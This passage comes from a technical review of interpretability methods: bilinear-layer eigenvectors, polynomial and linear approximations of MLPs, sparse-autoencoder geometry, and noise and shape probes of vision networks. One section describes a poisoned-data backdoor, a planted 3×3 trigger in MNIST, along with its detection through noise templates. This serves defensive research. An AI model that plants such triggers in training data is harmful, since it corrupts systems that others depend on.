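| $\max(0, a \cdot h)$ | 73% | 97% | 100% | 1 |
| $(a \cdot h)\max(0, b \cdot h)$ | 32% | 82% | 48% | 2 |
| $(a \cdot h)(b \cdot h)$ | 0% | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| $(a \cdot h)^2$ | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Gating can help a network even when the input has only one direction, because gated units can build a curve from quadratic pieces instead of straight ones. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) compares networks with $P$ parameters that approximate a function of a single number. Standard rectified units can achieve an error proportional to $1/P^2$, while gated units can achieve $1/P^3$, so doubling the number of parameters divides the error by eight instead of four. The derivation constructs the weights by hand, so it does not prove that training would find them.

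### From weights to eigenvectors

A direction in the output of an MLP usually collects contributions from many hidden units, so it can have many filters. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how to find them if all the hidden units are bilinear:

1. Choose an output direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5.
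2. Let $p_i$ be the amount that hidden unit $i$ contributes to that direction per unit of response, and add up the units' matrices to get $Q = \sum_i p_i\, a_i b_i^{\mathsf T}$.
3. Replace $Q$ with the average of itself and its transpose, which leaves the output unchanged.
4. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the result.

The layer's output in the chosen direction is then exactly

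$$\sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot h)^2$$

The procedure uses no data and makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of filters.

In one-layer bilinear networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, two matched the top stroke at different positions and two matched the bottom part. When networks of the same size were trained from different starting weights, their leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

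Networks trained without added noise had eigenvectors with large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Pearce and colleagues used those weights to hand-design a pattern that caused misclassifications when added to the edge of an image.

They also tested the method on a task with a known solution, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The method does not apply to the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear one to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or that image with light and dark swapped. A single squared filter can compute this, and the decomposition found one large positive eigenvalue whose eigenvector resembled the target.

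Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. They used sparse-autoencoder latents as output directions. One latent responded to negations such as "not" and favoured positive words such as "good". Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two filters with those eigenvalues has $a \cdot b = -0.04$ and $|a|\,|b| = 1.28$ by the formula for a bilinear unit, so the filters are about 92° apart.

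This fits what the latent computes. Inputs that signalled negation interacted strongly with inputs that signalled negative sentiment, but hardly at all with themselves. Either kind of input alone drives the positive and negative eigenvectors about equally, so the two eigenvectors' contributions cancel. Both kinds together drive the positive eigenvector much more strongly than the negative one. The two-eigenvector approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation overall, and 0.76 on inputs where the latent was active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand.

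Across many latents in this model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors usually gave a correlation above 0.75 (56% of the variance) on inputs that activated the latent. Training the autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. A low filter count may therefore reflect how well researchers chose the output direction as much as how the layer works.

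The method requires meaningful output directions, and in deep language models these come from autoencoders trained on data. As in every eigenvector method, the eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so each may mix several meaningful patterns. When layers are stacked, each eigenvector in one layer can serve as an output direction for the layer below, but the number of eigenvectors then grows exponentially with depth.

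Most deployed models have gated units with an activation function, so the decomposition does not apply to them exactly. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform nearly as well. In small language models trained for the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear units and 1.321 with Swish gates. With equal training time, the difference nearly vanished. They also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear units by gradually making its Swish function linear during 400 million tokens of extra training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a control with the same extra training. The conversion changed the weights, so the new model's filters may differ from the original's.

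### Polynomial approximations of a layer

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and approximate it with a polynomial. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) calculate the best linear or quadratic approximation from the weights, assuming Gaussian inputs.

For a layer of standard units, let the rows of $W_1$ be the units' filters and the columns of $W_2$ their output vectors. Stein's identity implies that the matrix of the best linear approximation is

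$$W_2\, D\, W_1$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the mean slope of each unit's activation function. In other words, each curve is replaced by a straight line with its average slope. A rectified unit that is active for half of the inputs gets a slope of 1/2, and one that is nearly always off gets a slope close to zero.

The same approach works for gated layers. If the input is white noise and a unit's filters are perpendicular, the best linear approximation keeps the linear filter $a$, scaled by the mean of $\phi(b \cdot h)$, and omits the gate filter $b$. The quadratic approximation includes $b$ by adding a term proportional to the product $(a \cdot h)(b \cdot h)$.

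Belrose and Rigg tested the approximations on a network with one hidden layer of rectified units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussian clouds, one per digit. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear approximation's unexplained variance began to rise sharply between training steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic approximation's error hardly changed. The network therefore seems to have learned a mostly linear function first and then added quadratic terms.

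These figures describe a small image classifier whose inputs were samples from the Gaussian mixture, which resembles this set of digits unusually well. The exact quadratic calculation required too much computation for the mixture, so Belrose and Rigg started from the solution for white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent.

They also performed a version of the null-stimulus test. The linear approximation depends on only ten directions in the image, one for each output. Removing the four most important directions from every test image reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although a person could still read the digits. The network therefore needed those directions to classify images, but its outputs may still have varied with what remained, because accuracy can be near chance even when the outputs are not constant.

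### Replacing MLPs with linear maps

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) measures how much a language model's predictions depend on the nonlinearity in its MLPs. One layer at a time, Balogh fitted a linear map from the MLP's inputs to its outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaced the MLP with this map, and measured the change in *perplexity*. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean prediction loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

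| Model | Increase for cheapest layer tested | Increase for most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The table excludes the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models.

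Nonlinearity mattered mostly for a small share of tokens. When a linear map replaced the MLP in a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in a token's loss was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. A simple classifier that chose between the linear map and the MLP at each position used the map for 25% to 56% of positions, depending on the layer, while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Tokens that required the MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles mostly did not require it in another, with a correlation of 0.04, so the word itself did not determine whether the MLP was needed.

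Balogh goes further and argues that some MLPs in GPT-2 Medium are harmful. Replacing the MLPs in four middle layers with linear maps and then training the rest of the model on Wikipedia text lowered perplexity by 10.2%, and by 13.5% with further training. But training the original model with the same total compute lowered perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version that mixed the linear maps with the original MLPs did better, at 17.3%, but its perplexity on fiction rose by about 20%. The experiment supports the claim that these layers need little nonlinearity, but not the claim that removing it entirely improves the model.

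Replacing a layer with a linear map can also do little harm because the layer contributes little. Balogh notes that if an MLP's output is small compared with the residual stream, even a highly nonlinear MLP changes the stream in a nearly linear way. The models in these tests had at most 2.8 billion parameters and used standard units, so the results may not carry over to larger models with gated units.

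### Near-linear layers with nonlinear units

Every hidden unit in GPT-2 and Pythia has exactly one filter on $h$, regardless of how much replacing its layer raises perplexity. This is true both in the layers where the replacement raised perplexity least and in the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, where it raised perplexity by 513%.

A layer can also be nearly linear when its units are not. Two opposed rectifiers can cancel each other's curvature exactly, as in the earlier example, but such pairs aren't necessary for approximate linearity. Suppose a layer adds the responses of 1,000 rectified units whose filters have length 1 and pairwise dot products of 0.1. For white-noise inputs, a linear fit explains 73% of the variance of each unit's response but 97% of the variance of their sum.

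When many units are added up, the straight parts of their responses dominate because they are more correlated than the curved parts. The correlation between two units' straight parts equals the dot product of their filters, 0.1. The curved parts depend mainly on the square of the filter output, so their correlation is about the square of the dot product, or 0.01. Each unit remains strongly nonlinear and is still off for half of the inputs.

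A unit can also be effectively linear because its inputs are limited. GELU is close to a straight line when its input is well above zero, so a unit whose input always falls in that range on ordinary text behaves almost linearly there. Other inputs might reach the curved part.

A linear map that reproduces the layer helps predict what the layer adds to the residual stream, but it does not show which inputs activate a particular unit.

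### Sparse-autoencoder latents

A basic sparse autoencoder computes the activation of latent $j$ as

$$f_j = \max(0,\, w_j \cdot h + c_j)$$

and approximates the input by $\hat h = \sum_j f_j d_j$, apart from a constant. The filter $w_j$ determines when the latent is active, and the *decoder direction* $d_j$ is what it contributes to the reconstruction. The two are separate sets of weights and can point in different directions. Each latent has exactly one filter on the activations that the autoencoder receives.

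Some popular variants do not fit this description. A *TopK* autoencoder keeps only the $k$ latents with the largest filter outputs and sets the rest to zero. A change in $h$ that raises the outputs of other filters can switch latent $j$ off even if $w_j \cdot h$ stays the same. The latent's response therefore depends on many filters, but while the latent is on, its response is still proportional to its own filter's output, up to a constant.

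Researchers often prefer latents to a model's own units because they expect latents to be easier to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the original units can work as well as latents for tracing which parts of a model perform a task. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing the right verb form for singular and plural subjects. About 200 MLP hidden units were enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms almost completely when all the others were fixed at their mean activations. Circuits made of latents had to be about the same size to do this.

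These units are gated, so each has two filters. To divide a unit's response among its inputs, Arora and colleagues hold part of the nonlinearity constant. Swish can be written as $u\,s(u)$, where $s(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. They treat $s$ as a fixed number at the current input and halve the gradient of the product, which gives the local filter

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s(b \cdot h)\,\big[(b \cdot h)\,a + (a \cdot h)\,b\big]$$

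The dot product of this local filter with $h$ exactly equals the unit's response. Without the halving, the product would be twice the response. The filter changes direction from one input to the next, so it explains individual responses but cannot replace the unit's two fixed filters.

### Features with more than one dimension

A latent with exactly one filter can still capture only part of what a model represents, because some features seem to occupy several dimensions. In the language model Mistral-7B, the average activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. Moving an activation around this ring changes which month the model predicts.

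Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an autoencoder tends to split such a feature into many pieces when each latent has only one decoder direction. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder may use only one latent at a time. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so each latent covers only the part of the circle near its decoder direction. If the reconstruction error must stay below 0.1, each latent covers about 11.5° and the circle needs 32 latents. If two latents can be active together, three directions 120° apart are enough to reproduce every point exactly.

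Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound. For a feature of size $t$ that fills a region of $d$ dimensions, a maximum error of $\varepsilon$, and at most $k$ active latents, the number of latents required grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

when $k$ is less than $d$. This count allows activations of either sign. With three dimensions and one active latent, halving the error at least quadruples the lower bound.

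Some autoencoders limit activity with a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which can encourage splitting even when enough latents can be active at once. For example, two latents may have perpendicular decoder directions of length 1, with a point halfway between them at distance 1 from the origin. To reproduce the point exactly, the two latents each need an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A third latent pointing at it needs an activation of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such intermediate directions lowers the average loss if the feature is spread evenly over a sphere, the penalty is not too large, and the activations are optimal for each input. The proof does not cover TopK autoencoders.

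They propose replacing individual latents with groups. Each group has several filters and decoder directions, and the autoencoder keeps the groups whose vectors of filter outputs have the largest norms. They trained such an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small with six directions per group, and compared it with three kinds of autoencoder that had one direction per latent and the same total number of decoder directions.

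One test used ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries. A linear classifier used either one group or up to six latents to identify which member of a family appeared in the text. It was correct 86.2% of the time with a group and at most 68.9% with latents. A single group therefore captured more of the variation within a family than up to six latents did.

The group autoencoder reconstructed GPT-2's activations somewhat less well than the one-direction autoencoders. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, measured relative to setting the activations to zero, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for the one-direction autoencoders. The groups were also slightly harder to describe in words. Explanations written by a language model scored 83.2% at predicting when a group would be active, compared with 86.3% to 88.4%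 for individual latents.

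## Noise and shape probes of trained vision networks

The weights of a vision network give each unit's filter on the layer below, but people want to know which images drive the unit. In three studies from 2018 and 2019, researchers addressed this by probing trained networks as physiologists probe neurons. They averaged white noise, presented a standard set of shapes, and searched for very different images that all drive the same unit.

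### Class templates

Psychologists also use noise to study perception. In a typical experiment, an observer looks at one of two faint signals hidden in noise and reports which it was. The *classification image* is

$$c = (\bar n^{12} + \bar n^{22}) - (\bar n^{11} + \bar n^{21})$$

where $\bar n^{sr}$ is the mean noise pattern on trials with signal $s$ and answer $r$. Its bright pixels are those where brighter noise made answer 2 more likely. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied this method to trained classifiers.

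A classifier has to choose a class even for an image of pure noise, so the signals are unnecessary. Borji and Lin fed one million white-noise images to a small convolutional network that recognised MNIST handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. For each digit, they averaged the noise images that the network assigned to it. This *class template* is a response-weighted average in which the response is 1 if the network chooses the class and 0 otherwise.

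The templates for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and digits began to appear after about 10,000 images. The same procedure applied to logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum per class and picks the largest, produced templates that did not look like digits.

They then used the templates to classify real digits, choosing the template with the largest dot product. Chance is 10%.

| Template | Accuracy on MNIST |
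|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Mean training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Borji and Lin suggest that the digit-like templates may mean that convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. But the logistic-regression templates looked less like digits and still classified nearly twice as many correctly, which is a reason for caution. This is probably because each logistic-regression score has the same gradient everywhere, so results from noise also hold for digits, whereas a convolutional network's gradients change with the input.

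Even for logistic regression, the template of class $k$ under Gaussian noise is a weighted sum of the differences $w_k - w_j$ between its weight vector and those of the other nine classes, rather than $w_k$ itself. These differences matter because the model chooses class $k$ when $w_k \cdot x$ plus a constant exceeds the corresponding sum for every other class. The coefficients are largest for the classes that most often nearly tie with $k$ on noise. With only two classes, there is one difference, and the template recovers its direction exactly.

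On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the templates from a convolutional network reached 23.7%, compared with 28.7% for the mean training images. For the largest test, which used networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Borji and Lin replaced white noise with noise that had some of the structure of photographs. They generated one million 32 × 32 pixel images, although the networks had learned from 224 × 224 pixel images.

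| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Classes never chosen for noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.180% | 564 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.152% | 539 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.118% | 998 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.104% | 999 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.102% | 999 |
| MNASNet | 0.082% | 922 |
| VGG-19 | 0.074% | 994 |

Guessing would get about 50 of the 50,000 test images right (0.1%), give or take about 7. ResNet-152 got 90 right and ResNet-101 got 76. The other five got between 37 and 59, which is consistent with guessing. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet assigned all one million noise images to a single class, which left nothing to compare. Borji and Lin expected better results from more samples and from noise at the networks' usual resolution.

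### Filters of individual units

Borji and Lin also averaged noise images weighted by the responses of individual units. In the first layer, the averages matched the network's *kernels*, the sets of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position. The averaging proof predicts this match, because a first-layer unit applies one filter directly to the pixels. The result confirms that the procedure works, but a researcher could have read the same filters from the weights.

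In deeper layers the averages still contained oriented edges and other structure, but they are harder to interpret because each one merges several filters. Suppose a second-layer unit adds up rectified first-layer outputs:

$$r = \sum_j w_j \max(0,\, v_j \cdot x)$$

For Gaussian white noise with variance 1, the response-weighted average of the noise is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j v_j$, where $w_j$ is the unit's weight on filter $v_j$. Many different sets of filters give the same average. If the unit gives equal weight to a filter and its negative, the two cancel in the average, although the unit responds strongly to both patterns.

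*Pooling*, in which a unit takes the largest of several neighbouring outputs, causes a similar problem. Suppose a unit pools four rectified outputs whose filters are shifted copies that don't overlap. Each copy's output is the largest and above zero for 15/64 of noise images, so the average is an equal mixture of all four copies. This mixture looks like one large pattern, even though any one of the four small patterns is enough to drive the unit.

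Some rectified units in the CIFAR-10 network never responded to noise, so averaging the noise weighted by their responses produced no filter. Borji and Lin therefore replaced the rectifiers in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. This solved the problem but changed the network under study. Since $\tanh(-u) = -\tanh(u)$, a sum of tanh units without added constants gives opposite responses to opposite inputs, so it can't respond equally to a pattern and its negative. Averaging misses such equal responses, so the deeper filters from the tanh network may look cleaner than averages from a rectified network would.

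### Covariance of responses and of weights

Borji and Lin left covariance analysis to future work, but *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) had already described such an analysis for an artificial network that learned without labels. The inputs were 500,000 random colour frames of 10 × 10 pixels, and the units came from a layer meant to resemble complex cells. Each of the four units shown had several excitatory and several suppressive directions. A unit's excitatory directions had similar preferences but differed in phase and stripe spacing, as one would expect of complex cells. The analysis did not remove the average first, so one outlying direction in each unit may just repeat the filter that the average would have found.

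Nobody seems to have run a covariance analysis on a standard image classifier since. It would be computationally feasible, at least in the early layers. Units in one of the deeper layers that Borji and Lin probed receive 14 × 14 colour pixels, or 588 entries. With one million noise images, covariance analysis could detect any filter that changes the variance by more than about 4%, assuming that the unit responds roughly like a single rectifier.

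*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) instead applies covariance to the weights. It treats the small grid of weights connecting one channel to another as a vector, and computes the covariance of these vectors across all pairs of channels in a layer. The eigenvectors were similar across depths, grid sizes and data sets, and were only slightly distorted in a network trained on ImageNet with random labels. The paper concludes that most learning takes place in how the network combines channels. The channels a deeper unit draws on may therefore reveal more about what it has learned than the spatial pattern of its filter.

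### Noise and the training data

The main objection to using white noise is that it looks nothing like a network's training images. In a rectified network, noise images may lie in linear regions that contain no photographs. The averages would then describe behaviour that never matters in use.

Some of Borji and Lin's results support this objection. The MNIST network classified most of the noise as the digit 8. In the CIFAR-10 network, the mean activations for noise and for real images were less alike in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected layer near the output. The class templates also had little influence on how the MNIST network classified real digits. When the researchers mixed a template with a digit in equal parts, the network classified the mixture as the template's class 10.2% of the time, which is about chance. Mixing in the mean image of the class instead raised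 the rate to 28.0%.

Borji and Lin responded by making the noise more like the training data. They described each MNIST training image as a weighted sum of 960 small striped patterns and found the 250 combinations of weights that varied most across images. They then generated new images by giving those combinations random strengths. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,520 striped patterns and 600 combinations in each colour channel.

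| Data set | White noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.8% | 35.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | not reported | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 21.7% |

Structured noise improved the templates for digits but made them slightly worse for photographs, so it does not settle the objection. Even the gain on MNIST is hard to interpret, because structured noise is correlated and its average is biased towards the directions in which the noise varies most. Here those directions are the patterns common in digits, and the researchers do not describe correcting for the bias. The templates could therefore improve because they contain more of the training data, without describing the network any better. The mean training images, which involve no network, reached 63.1%.

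Structured noise can also leave some classes with almost no images. The Fashion-MNIST network assigned 484,047 of one million structured images to one class and 3 to another, so the second class's template was the mean of three images.

Researchers can test the objection directly on an artificial unit. The noise average equals the unit's mean gradient at noise images, so they can compute its mean gradient at photographs and compare the two. A large difference would show that noise is a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

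### Finding a planted patch

Noise can be useful because it differs from the data. Someone who tampers with training data can teach a network to respond to a trigger that ordinary test images never contain. Borji and Lin simulated this by placing a 3 × 3 cross in the top left corner of half of the zeros in MNIST and labelling those images as ones. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified every zero with the cross as a one.

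The templates computed from white noise had a strong spot where the cross had been. The method also located a mark added to eights that the researchers labelled as nines, and one added to photographs of birds that they labelled as cats. Among a million noise images, many slightly resemble the trigger by chance, and these shift the network's choice often enough for the pattern to appear in the average.

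The gradient of the training loss, averaged over MNIST images, showed only a faint trace at the same place. Saturation is one probable reason, since the loss is nearly flat around images that the network already classifies with confidence. The trigger had a fixed position in all three tests. A trigger that could appear anywhere would be spread across the template and much harder to see.

### Shapes shown to AlexNet

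Physiologists also use simple stimuli to test particular hypotheses. Many neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway, respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. In *‘Artiphysiology’ reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) looked for the same selectivity in AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs.

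They used the stimuli from an earlier study of V4, which consisted of 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations, or 362 images in all. The model they fitted describes each point on an outline by its curvature $c$, which is positive for bulges and negative for dents, and by its angular position $a$ around the centre. A unit's preference is a bump in the plane of these two numbers:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c - \mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a - \mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

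Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ are the preferred curvature and position, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ determine how far an outline can depart from them. The model is a single template in shape coordinates. Because curvature is a nonlinear function of the pixels, a good fit does not imply that the unit applies a single filter to the pixels.

AlexNet has 22,096 distinct units, not counting copies of the same unit at other positions. About 13% did not respond to any shape, and Pospisil and colleagues excluded units that responded to far fewer or far more shapes than V4 neurons do. They then compared how well the model fit the remaining units with how well it fit 109 V4 neurons. From the second layer on, the median correlation between model and response was somewhat higher in AlexNet than in V4. But V4 responses are noisy, unlike AlexNet's, and after a correction for this noise the V4 median was higher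 than that of any AlexNet layer.

The model fit the best AlexNet units almost as well as the best neurons, with a correlation of 0.77 for one unit in the seventh layer and 0.80 for the best-fitted neuron. Training was important, since only about 14% of units in a network with random weights had correlations above 0.5. Shuffling the responses among the shapes reduced 99% of the correlations to below 0.07, so the model was not flexible enough to fit arbitrary responses.

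A correlation of 0.77 leaves 41% of the variance unexplained. In an AlexNet unit, all of this remaining variance comes from selectivity that the curvature model does not describe.

A V4 neuron also keeps its preferences when the shapes move within its receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues measured this *translation invariance* on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the responses at different positions are perfectly correlated. Only the four deepest of AlexNet's eight layers had medians close to or above that of 39 V4 neurons. The seventh-layer unit scored 0.91. In the last layers of the untrained network, very few units reached the medians of the same layers in the trained network, so pooling and shared kernels alone don't produce this invariance.

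This measure helps show whether a unit needs more than one filter, because moving a shape has the same effect on a single-filter unit as moving the filter the opposite way. If the filter contains any fine detail, shifting it changes the unit's shape preferences. A unit that is selective for shape and keeps the same preferences across many positions therefore needs several filters on the pixels.

A good fit to the curvature model can mislead, as one second-layer unit shows. Its responses had a correlation of 0.78 with the model, which indicated a preference for sharp points at the upper left. But when the shapes were moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit's preferences became almost unrelated to those at the centre, even though its overall response was still 87% of its maximum. The photographs that drove it most contained lines at one orientation, whether or not those lines were part of an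 object's edge. Among the 362 shapes, those with a sharp point at the upper left also had long edges at that orientation, so responses to the shapes alone could not show whether the unit preferred the point or the orientation.

In layers 3 to 5, the best photographs agreed more often with the curvature model. One unit responded to the rounded lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the deepest layers, shape was only part of what drove the units. For the ten units per layer that most resembled V4 neurons, the response to the best photograph was about twice the response to the best shape in layers 2 to 4, and more than eight times as large in layer 8.

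Pospisil and colleagues also used individual AlexNet units as models of V4 neurons. The curvature model predicted 56 neurons better, and the best AlexNet unit predicted 53 better. The difference was significant for only 21 neurons. The curvature model also explained most of the variance that the units explained.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) later questioned whether single units are the right elements to describe. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, they compared AlexNet's units with the principal components of its activations and found that the components described the network more completely and were easier to interpret. Pospisil (2021), in *The estimation and explanation of tuning curves in intermediate visual areas*, still studied single units but developed a method to trace a unit's selectivity and invariance to the covariance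 of its inputs.

### Different images that drive the same unit

Another common way to study a unit is to search for the image that drives it most, starting from noise and following the gradient. This can't reveal invariance, because the search returns a striped patch for both a simple cell and a complex cell, and nothing in that image shows that the complex cell would respond to the stripes wherever they appeared.

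Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, searched for a whole set of images at once. They adjusted the images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to maximise

$$\sum_i y(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $y$ is the unit's response, $P$ is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and $d$ is the distance between two images, measured by the activations of the preceding layer. The second term keeps the images closer to the training distribution than white noise is. The third pushes the two most similar images apart.

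The minimum distance works better here than the mean because only the minimum is higher for a set of images that covers all phases. For example, six striped images that differ only in phase have a mean separation of 108° whether they are evenly spaced around the cycle or split into two clusters of three at opposite phases. Their minimum separation is 60° when they are evenly spaced and 0° when they are clustered.

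For each unit, the researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ that kept the mean response above 90% of its maximum. They also scaled every image to the same vector length. Otherwise, even a single-filter unit could respond equally to an unlimited variety of images, because adding a pattern perpendicular to the filter doesn't change the response. When the length is fixed, a rectified unit with one filter and no threshold responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle between image and filter, so images that reach 90% of the maximum must lie within 26° of the filter and within 52° of each other. A complex cell, by contrast, responds fully to two images that are exact opposites.

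The method first passed a test on a model complex cell with imperfect invariance. The six images spread evenly over all phases when the distance term was included, whereas four of them converged on the same stripes without it.

Cadena and colleagues then applied the method to VGG-19, focusing on its fifth convolutional layer, which best predicted V1 neurons. All 256 units in that layer tolerated more variety than the units of a network with random weights. The distance term increased the minimum distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100 while reducing the response by no more than 10%. Some units responded to a texture in any position. One responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. Others required a shape in a fixed place but tolerated small deformations. One of these detected circular outlines of various sizes and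 colours in the lower half of its receptive field.

Two indices measured these properties. For the *shift index*, the researchers generated a large texture whose crops drove the unit as strongly as possible on average. They divided the mean response to the crops by the mean response to the diverse images. A complex cell scores close to 1. A rectified unit with one striped filter scores about 0.32, because its mean response as the stripes slide past is $1/\pi$ of its maximum. Some units kept high responses at every shift, which is strong evidence that a single striped filter does not describe them.

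For the *linear combination index*, the researchers averaged pairs of the diverse images, restored their original length, and compared the responses before and after. A rectified unit with one filter cannot score below 1 if it responds to both images in each pair, because averaging preserves the mean filter output and restoring the length can only increase it. The two-filter model of a complex cell also scores 1. Units that preferred textures often scored well below 1, because the average of two shifted grids is not the same kind of grid. Their responses are therefore more complicated than either model predicts. Shape detectors scored higher. In most layers, units that scored high on one index tended to score low on the other. Within the third block of VGG-19, which begins with the fifth convolutional layer, shift invariance decreased with depth.

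Not all networks trained on photographs develop phase invariance. Cadena and colleagues found almost no phase-invariant units in the early layers of ResNet-50, which learned the same task as VGG-19, but they found many units that tolerated local deformations. They suggest that this difference could explain why VGG networks work better for generating textures and transferring artistic styles.

They also applied the method to a three-layer network trained to predict the responses of V1 neurons, and found the phase-selective and phase-invariant types already known from simple and complex cells. They conclude that V1 cells probably have no other major invariance. That inference depends on how accurately the fitted network predicts V1 responses, and a three-layer network of this kind explained about half of their repeatable variance.

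The networks in these studies are all convolutional or simpler. Vision transformers, which many current systems use, cut an image into patches and apply a linear map to the pixels of each patch, so each output of this first step has exactly one pixel filter. The contrast between VGG-19 and ResNet-50 gives little basis for predicting how invariant a transformer's later units are, so researchers would have to measure this in each model.

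## Explaining a unit as a weighted sum of concepts

People usually describe deep vision units in words, such as "responds to dogs' paws" or "responds to steeples". A *concept-based linear explanation* turns a description of this kind into a numerical prediction. It estimates the response to an image $x$ as

$$\hat r(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where each $c_i$ is a named concept such as "dog", $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the concept is present in the image, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant.

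The weighted sum is a single filter, with no nonlinear curve after it, applied to concept scores instead of pixels. The scores come from human labels or from another deep network, so the prediction is linear in the concepts but highly nonlinear in the pixels. Moving a dog across a picture changes thousands of pixels but barely changes the score for "dog". A unit that the weighted sum fits well can therefore have any number of pixel filters.

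### From images to weights

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) developed an automatic method for finding the concepts and weights. They tested it mainly on the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, measuring a unit's response as its mean activation over the image. They used 50,000 photographs, with 70% for fitting, 10% for choosing concepts and 20% for testing.

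1. **Score the concepts.** One version uses ImageNet's own labels, with broader categories such as "mammal" added. The other uses SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text. SigLIP converts the image and the concept's name into vectors, and an S-shaped curve turns their dot product into a probability. Oikarinen and Weng adjusted the curve so that the probabilities matched ImageNet's labels. Their list for SigLIP had 8,438 concepts.
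2. **Fit a sparse regression.** The weights minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i (0.99\,|w_i| + 0.005\,w_i^2)$. The first part of the penalty sets most weights to zero.
3. **Select a few concepts.** The search tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, each in combination with those already selected, and keeps the one that most improves the correlation with the unit's responses. It stops at ten concepts, or when no candidate raises the correlation by at least 0.02.
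4. **Refit the weights.** Ordinary least squares, without a penalty, gives the final weights of the selected concepts.

The third step starts from the highest weights, so the explanation is more likely to include concepts that raise the unit's response than concepts that suppress it.

For ResNet-50, explanations had between four and five concepts on average. Using labels, the method explained one unit as

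$$\hat r = 2.12\,\text{lemur} + 1.19\,\text{beverage} + 0.36\,\text{mammal} + 0.44$$

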